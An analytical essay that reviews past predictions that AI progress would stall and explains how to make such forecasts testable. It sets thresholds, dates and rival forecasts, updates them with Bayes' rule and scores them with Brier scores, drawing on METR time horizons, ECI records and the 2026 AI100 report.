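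In 2022 Marcus went beyond saying that scaling was not enough and predicted that deep learning would prove "only a tiny part of what we need to build" to get trustworthy AI. Today's leading systems still rely mainly on neural networks. But he counted AlphaGo, the program that beat a top Go player in 2016, as a hybrid because it searches through possible moves. Under a definition that broad, almost any successful system could support his view. His claim about general intelligence also cannot be tested yet, because the leading developers added other techniques before anyone learned how far scaling alone would go.

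### November 2024 and August 2025

The press reports of November 2024 were mainly about one input, pretraining. OpenAI's next large model had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than the company had hoped. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 three months later. It was more capable than GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining had helped, but the reasoning model o1 already outperformed it.

The reports were right that pretraining was producing disappointing gains. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell only slowly for the next 15 months, until February 2026. But anyone who concluded from the reports that capability was about to stall was wrong, since the longest time horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026.

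When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators were disappointed, and some concluded that progress was running out. The name probably raised expectations because it invited comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although OpenAI had released several better models since GPT-4, including o3 less than four months before GPT-5. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. At that pace, horizons would double every six months. This was close to the long-run trend but slower than the average for early 2025, so people had some reason to be disappointed.

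Critics who predicted a stall after GPT-5's release had little reason to expect one. Over the next 15 months, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose slightly faster than it had in the 14 months before the release, so predictions that capability would stop rising in that period were wrong. Many of the complaints can't be tested because they included no measure or date.

### Radiologists and robotaxis

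Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, predicted rapid progress instead. According to Nautilus, he told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better than them within five years. In March 2022, after that deadline had passed, Marcus wrote that AI had not replaced a single radiologist, and he repeated this two years later.

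Hinton's forecast was wrong, and following his advice could have done harm. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have had no new ones from about 2021. One reason the forecast failed is that reading images is only part of the job. Marcus noted that the AI systems of 2022 relied mostly on images and made little use of a patient's written history, which can change what a shadow on a scan means.

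Timetables for driverless cars were also far too optimistic. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020 and began a small service in Texas in 2025, with a Tesla employee in each car. A car that drives well for an hour can still be far too dangerous to use as a taxi, because it may fail in rare situations. Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, so the driver had to take over.

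Sceptics made mistakes about driverless cars too. In March 2024, Marcus wrote that there was still no commercial rollout, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020.

### Forecasters who expected progress

Even people who expected AI to improve have often underestimated how quickly it would. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The record was then 6.9%. Their median forecast was about 13% for June 2022 and just over 50% for June 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%.

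The forecasters correctly predicted that scores would rise, but they expected a gain of 6 percentage points in the first year, and the actual gain was 43. Models reached the score forecast for 2025 three years early. Google had combined several improvements in Minerva, including a very large pretrained model, extra training on mathematical text, step-by-step reasoning and a vote among many attempts at each problem. A forecaster who allowed for only one of these would have expected much less progress.

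In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have on software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up.

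The February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 made 24 hours look much too low. In March she wrote that she had underestimated AI and now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 3.6 months would give a similar figure, taking 12 hours to about 96 by the end of December.

METR's November result of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's January median than to her March figure. At the same pace, the longest horizon would be about 35 hours at the end of December, which is still within her original range. It would have to grow almost fourfold in six weeks to reach 100 hours by then.

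But METR switched to new, harder tasks between the two forecasts and the result. Cotra's March figure was for the kind of software tasks in the old collection, while the November figure comes from the new ones. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on the new tasks, the best model in February would have had a horizon of about 4.3 hours on them. METR's February estimate on the old collection was 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. The new tasks may give horizons about a third as long, or the February estimate may have been too high.

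Cotra's January forecast looks accurate on METR's new tasks. Her March forecast can't be tested on the old tasks, because METR can't use them to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March she already doubted that METR could make enough long tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year. She also wondered whether the measure would still mean much for projects lasting weeks, since people can usually divide these into shorter tasks.

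### What the record can show

| Prediction | Measure | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Reading scans better than radiologists | 2021 | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2018 | None | None | Untestable as a stall |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Wrong |
| Pesenti, 2019 | Affordable compute for one experiment | Almost immediate | Wrong |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | Cost of lower error rates | "Soon", with 2025 for ImageNet | Wrong about the limit |
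| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Growth of training compute | Two to three years | Right about an input only |
| Marcus, 2022 | None | None | Wrong about scaling, untestable about general intelligence |
| Lohn, 2023 | Growth of training compute | None | Right about an input only |
| Press reports, November 2024 | Gains from pretraining | None | Right about an input only |
| Reactions to GPT-5, August 2025 | Usually none | Usually none | Wrong or untestable |

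This record is biased towards famous failures because people remember them. Marcus says no other essay of his has attracted ridicule from so many people, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, but few people outside the field have heard of Lohn and Musser's correct forecast. Marcus's 2018 paper quotes François Chollet, then at Google, who thought deep learning had reached diminishing returns in areas such as vision and speech by 2017. He may have been right about ImageNet, where the best error rate fell only from 11.5% to 9% between 2020 and 2022. Hardly anyone mentions his prediction, perhaps because progress in language models soon overshadowed it.

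The cases also overlap. Marcus made two of the predictions, and Lohn wrote or co-wrote two others. Thompson's group and CSET both relied on OpenAI's 2018 measurements of compute, and Lohn and Musser thanked Thompson for his comments. The early forecasts that data would run out and that longer lead times would slow OpenAI were also premature, and they concern some of the same inputs.

How much past failures count against the next prediction depends on whether they were independent. If n independent predictions have failed and nothing else is known, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of being right. After eight independent failures, that chance is 10%. If the eight were different people repeating two arguments, n is 2 and the chance is 25%.

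Even that calculation assumes that a stall is equally likely in every period, which isn't true of a technology approaching a limit. If someone had predicted every five years from 1930 that airliner speeds would level off within five years, the first six predictions, made from 1930 to 1955, would have been wrong, and the one made in 1960 would have been right.

All the failed predictions since 2018 also come from years when the compute used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year or faster. Their failure therefore doesn't show what will happen if that growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects once spending stops rising.

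## How can a new prediction of a stall be tested?

Anyone can test a prediction of a stall if its author states in advance what would prove it wrong. Few past predictions met this standard, so many of them ended in arguments about what they had meant. The same procedure works for optimistic forecasts:

1. Name the link in the loop from revenue to capability that will break. "Chip supply will hold back training" and "customers will stop paying" need different evidence.
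2. Choose a measure that is still far from its ceiling.
3. Set a threshold and a date, and say whose figures will decide the result.
4. Write down what the rival view predicts for the same measure on the same date. If both views predict the same thing, the result can't favour either.
5. List the early signs and the order in which they should appear.
6. Attach a probability, and score it when the date arrives.

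A model that answers every valid question on a benchmark correctly may still score well below 100%, because some of the questions may be invalid. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in common benchmarks, from 2% of MMLU Math to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives an 85% probability that a frontier model will pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. That forecast has a measure, a threshold, a date and a probability, but a benchmark on which models are likely to score 90% can measure little further progress.

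Forecasters should also compare the threshold with the existing trend. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the people who bet on slow progress admits overlooking that past trends pointed to a loss "unless progress slows down by a lot". For example, if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, they will reach about 350 hours by the end of 2027. They will stay below 100 hours only if the doubling time lengthens to at least about seven months.

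### The AI100 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's 12 main findings. In the first, the panel defines scaling as building AI with "ever more compute and ever more data" and writes that it "is running into data and compute constraints, shifting the frontier toward reasoning" and inference compute.

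Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, quotes the panel as saying "AI is not yet paying its way." The headline goes further than the panel, which doesn't predict a stall in any of its 12 findings. In the last one, the panel writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five did.

The panel therefore makes one claim about inputs and another about money. Neither has a threshold or a date, so anyone testing the claims has to choose them. The thresholds below are examples, and the second forecast adds a claim about capability that the panel did not make.

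| Claim | Forecast that could fail | Rival forecast | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is constrained | The world's AI computing capacity will grow less than twofold in 2027, by Epoch AI's estimate | About 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold growth in the past year, down from an average of 3.3-fold since 2022 |
| The constraints slow capability | The record ECI score will be below 190 at the end of 2027 | About 195 | A record of 174 in November, after a rise of 24 points in 15 months |
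| AI is not paying its way | Anthropic will report an operating loss for 2027 | An operating profit | An operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |

At the recent pace of 1.6 points a month, the record would reach about 195, and at half that pace it would reach about 184. The threshold of 190 is about midway between these predictions, so a result of 189 or 191 would settle the bet but would hardly favour either view.

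Genewein and colleagues describe a bolder rival view, in which effective compute grows about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. They also write that AI progress may "equally" run into the natural limits of current methods by then. A reader can't score these statements until someone assigns each a probability.

The slower growth in computing capacity supports the panel's claim about compute. The claim about data is harder to check because no company publishes a figure that would settle it. Any constraints had not yet slowed growth in the ECI or METR's time horizons by November.

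### What would count as paying its way?

The third forecast depends on an accounting choice. Anthropic made a loss in the first nine months of 2026, but it would have made a profit of about $0.7 billion without the $2.0 billion of donation charges in the third quarter. Whoever makes the forecast must say beforehand whether such charges count.

An operating profit at Anthropic also wouldn't show whether the cloud companies will recover what they spend on equipment. By the break-even calculation, $1 trillion of equipment needs about four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that spending far exceeds revenue. Average yearly capital spending on AI has reached 3.6% of GDP, a larger share than railways or electrification took.

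Constantin reports that the panel also found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Other evidence from 2026 supports this. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI has had only small effects on productivity growth and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reports that only technology companies are benefiting so far. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高雅, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80% of whom said AI had not measurably changed employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years.

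These findings fit the panel's claim, but they would also fit a technology whose economic benefits come later. The economist Nicholas Bloom points out in the same report that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. AI can also be worth much more to its users than the revenue it brings in. According to the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, American consumers were getting about $172 billion of value a year from generative AI by early 2026, mostly from tools that were free or nearly free.

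National statistics could confirm only a very large effect of AI on the economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model several futures for the American economy. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. The effect would be obvious in their extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15% a year.

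### The order of the early signs

If investors and lenders stop funding AI, the effects should take years to reach the models. The delays below are rough estimates based on construction times and the errors in capability measurements.

| Sign | When it should appear | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and financing shrink | First | Lenders were more cautious, but Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion |
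| Computing capacity grows more slowly | One to two years later, once builders have finished current projects | Growth had eased to 2.6-fold a year |
| The largest training runs stop growing | Within months of the capacity shortage, or later if developers shift chips from other uses | Most developers did not publish the size of their runs |
| Capability records stop rising | With the next models, plus four to nine months to be sure of a complete stall | No slowdown on the ECI or METR's time horizons |
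| Revenue grows more slowly | After customers see that new models are no better | Anthropic's growth had slowed, but its models were still improving |

Despite lenders' caution, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave an 87% chance that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would be at least 30% higher in 2026 than in 2025 (*What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*).

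Lenders' caution came too late to have caused the slower growth in capacity. When lenders drew back, builders had already started most of the data centres that opened in 2026, so the slower growth fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of money.

Much of this order would reverse if the cause were that larger training runs had stopped producing better models. Developers would see it first in their own results. New capability records would stop next, then revenue growth, and chip orders might fall last. So if capability stalls while orders and capacity are still growing fast, a forecaster who expected a lack of money to cause the stall should lose confidence in that explanation, even though the stall has arrived.

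### How much should one weak year change the forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a slowdown has begun. Suppose also that a weak year, with few new records, is 80% likely during a slowdown and 10% likely otherwise. All of these numbers are invented. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a slowdown, and 16 of those would bring a weak year. The other 80 would bring 8 weak years. A slowdown would therefore lie behind 16 of the 24 weak years, so the forecaster should raise the probability from 20% to 67%:

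(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

This is Bayes' rule, and the forecaster must also apply it to strong years. With the same numbers, a strong year lowers the probability of a stall from 20% to about 5%.

Measurement errors make each year's result weaker evidence. Suppose a quarter of weak years are mislabeled as strong, and a quarter of strong years as weak. The measure would then show a weak year 65% of the time during a slowdown (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) and 30% of the time otherwise (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25). A year measured as weak would raise the probability of a slowdown only to 35%.

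| Share of years the measure labels wrongly | Probability of a slowdown after a reported weak year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 20% |

A forecaster learns nothing from a measure that is wrong half the time. Adding a second measure helps if its errors are unrelated to the first's. If each is wrong a quarter of the time and both show a weak year, the probability rises to 51%. A second score based on the same benchmarks would add much less.

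Real measures can be very noisy, as METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Interpreting the evidence adds more uncertainty. METR's study of Anthropic reports that staff at both organizations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

The missing effect in productivity statistics is also weak evidence because it was likely whether or not AI will eventually cover its costs. Suppose, to invent two more numbers, that the chance of seeing no effect by 2026 was 95% if AI will never cover its costs and 90% if it eventually will. Someone who had put the chance that it never will at 20% should then raise it only to 21%, even if the statistics were perfect. Developers' accounts could change the forecast much more, since several years of growing losses would be far more likely if AI will never cover its costs than if it eventually will.

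### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Khoja's forecast of 85% scores 0.0225 if a model passes the threshold in time and 0.7225 if none does.

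The next table uses invented probabilities and outcomes to score two imaginary forecasters on the three AI100 forecasts. It assumes that computing capacity more than doubles, the ECI record passes 190 and Anthropic makes a loss.

| Forecast | Outcome | Sceptic's probability | Sceptic's score | Optimist's probability | Optimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows less than twofold | 0 | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
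| ECI record stays below 190 | 0 | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Anthropic makes an operating loss | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 0.11 |

The optimist does better overall, although the sceptic was right about the money. Three forecasts are too few to show who has better judgement, especially since a shortage of chips could affect all of them.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 90% instead would raise it to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and a higher score is worse.

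### A question that nobody could settle by measurement

Manifold's *will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* is a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, it will seem that deep learning had hit a wall by the end of 2025. Its rules define a wall as a rate of progress in underlying capabilities that "has slowed greatly compared to the pace of 2021-2023". They sensibly exclude economic effects, but they don't name a measure or specify how much slower counts as "greatly". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz will judge the outcome by his view of the consensus, with a poll if necessary.

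Traders soon disagreed about what the question meant. One asked whether the answer would be yes if every new model was better but the gains were small and far more expensive. Another thought steady improvement ruled out a wall, and a third replied that the definition allowed steady improvement at a slower pace. A trader betting on a slowdown and one betting against a stall could therefore both have expected to win.

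A poll would also measure mood. During the disappointment over GPT-5, it might have favoured a wall whatever the measurements showed.

A better test would have been whether METR's time horizon took more than 420 days to double in 2024 and 2025, which is twice the historical figure of about 210 days. The answer would have been a clear no, since the estimates were 185 days for 2024 and 135 for early 2025. Mowshowitz will probably reach the same answer, having written in November 2026 that a doubling in the pace of progress was "what has been obviously happening".

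The rules of a similar question, Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, contradict its title. The title refers to a wall between 2023 and 2025, but the rules compare the best model of 2026 with the best of 2025. Under the rules, the question also resolves "No" if there is no significant progress that year and "Yes" otherwise. When the price was 21%, it therefore implied a 21% chance of a wall to a trader who had read only the title, but a 79% chance to one who had read the rules.

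### Common escapes

Both sides can avoid being proved wrong by switching benchmarks after seeing the results. A sceptic can point to a harder test that models still fail once they pass an old one, and an optimist can point to a newer test on which scores are climbing once they flatten on an old one. The new test may well be better, and Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations.

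Even a precise question can become ambiguous if the tasks used to measure progress change. Traders on Manifold gave a 96% chance that METR's time horizon would exceed 20 hours in 2026. METR's later result of 27 hours came from its new tasks, so it doesn't settle the question for the old ones. The question should have specified either the old tasks or whatever tasks METR was using at the end of the year.

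Redefining scaling also lets both sides accept the same facts and claim to have been right. Marcus defended his 2022 article by saying it targeted "pure scaling", meaning adding only more data and compute. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* accepts that the gains from larger pretraining runs have reportedly levelled off, but argues that pretraining is only one part of AI development.

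The AI100 panel's wording could cause the same dispute. The panel defines scaling partly as using ever more compute, then describes a shift towards reasoning, which also uses more compute. If reasoning models kept improving because developers spent ten times as much on reinforcement learning, readers could disagree about whether scaling had ended or continued. Forecasters should therefore name pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute separately.

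Either side can also use share prices to avoid admitting that its prediction failed. A sceptic can cite a fall in technology shares as evidence that AI has stopped improving, and an optimist can cite a record IPO as evidence that it hasn't. Falling prices may show that investors expect lower profits or higher interest rates, but they don't make existing models less capable. When technology shares fell in November 2026, time horizons were still growing rapidly.

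*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* avoids this confusion by using only revenue. One person staked $5,000 against another's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026, which implies a crash probability of 5/30, or about 17%. A crash requires at least two of three events: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia.

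These thresholds are clear, but the companies have outgrown them. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion could fall by 99% and still be about twice the threshold. A new bet could define a crash as a 50% fall from each company's highest quarterly revenue, so the threshold rises as the companies grow.
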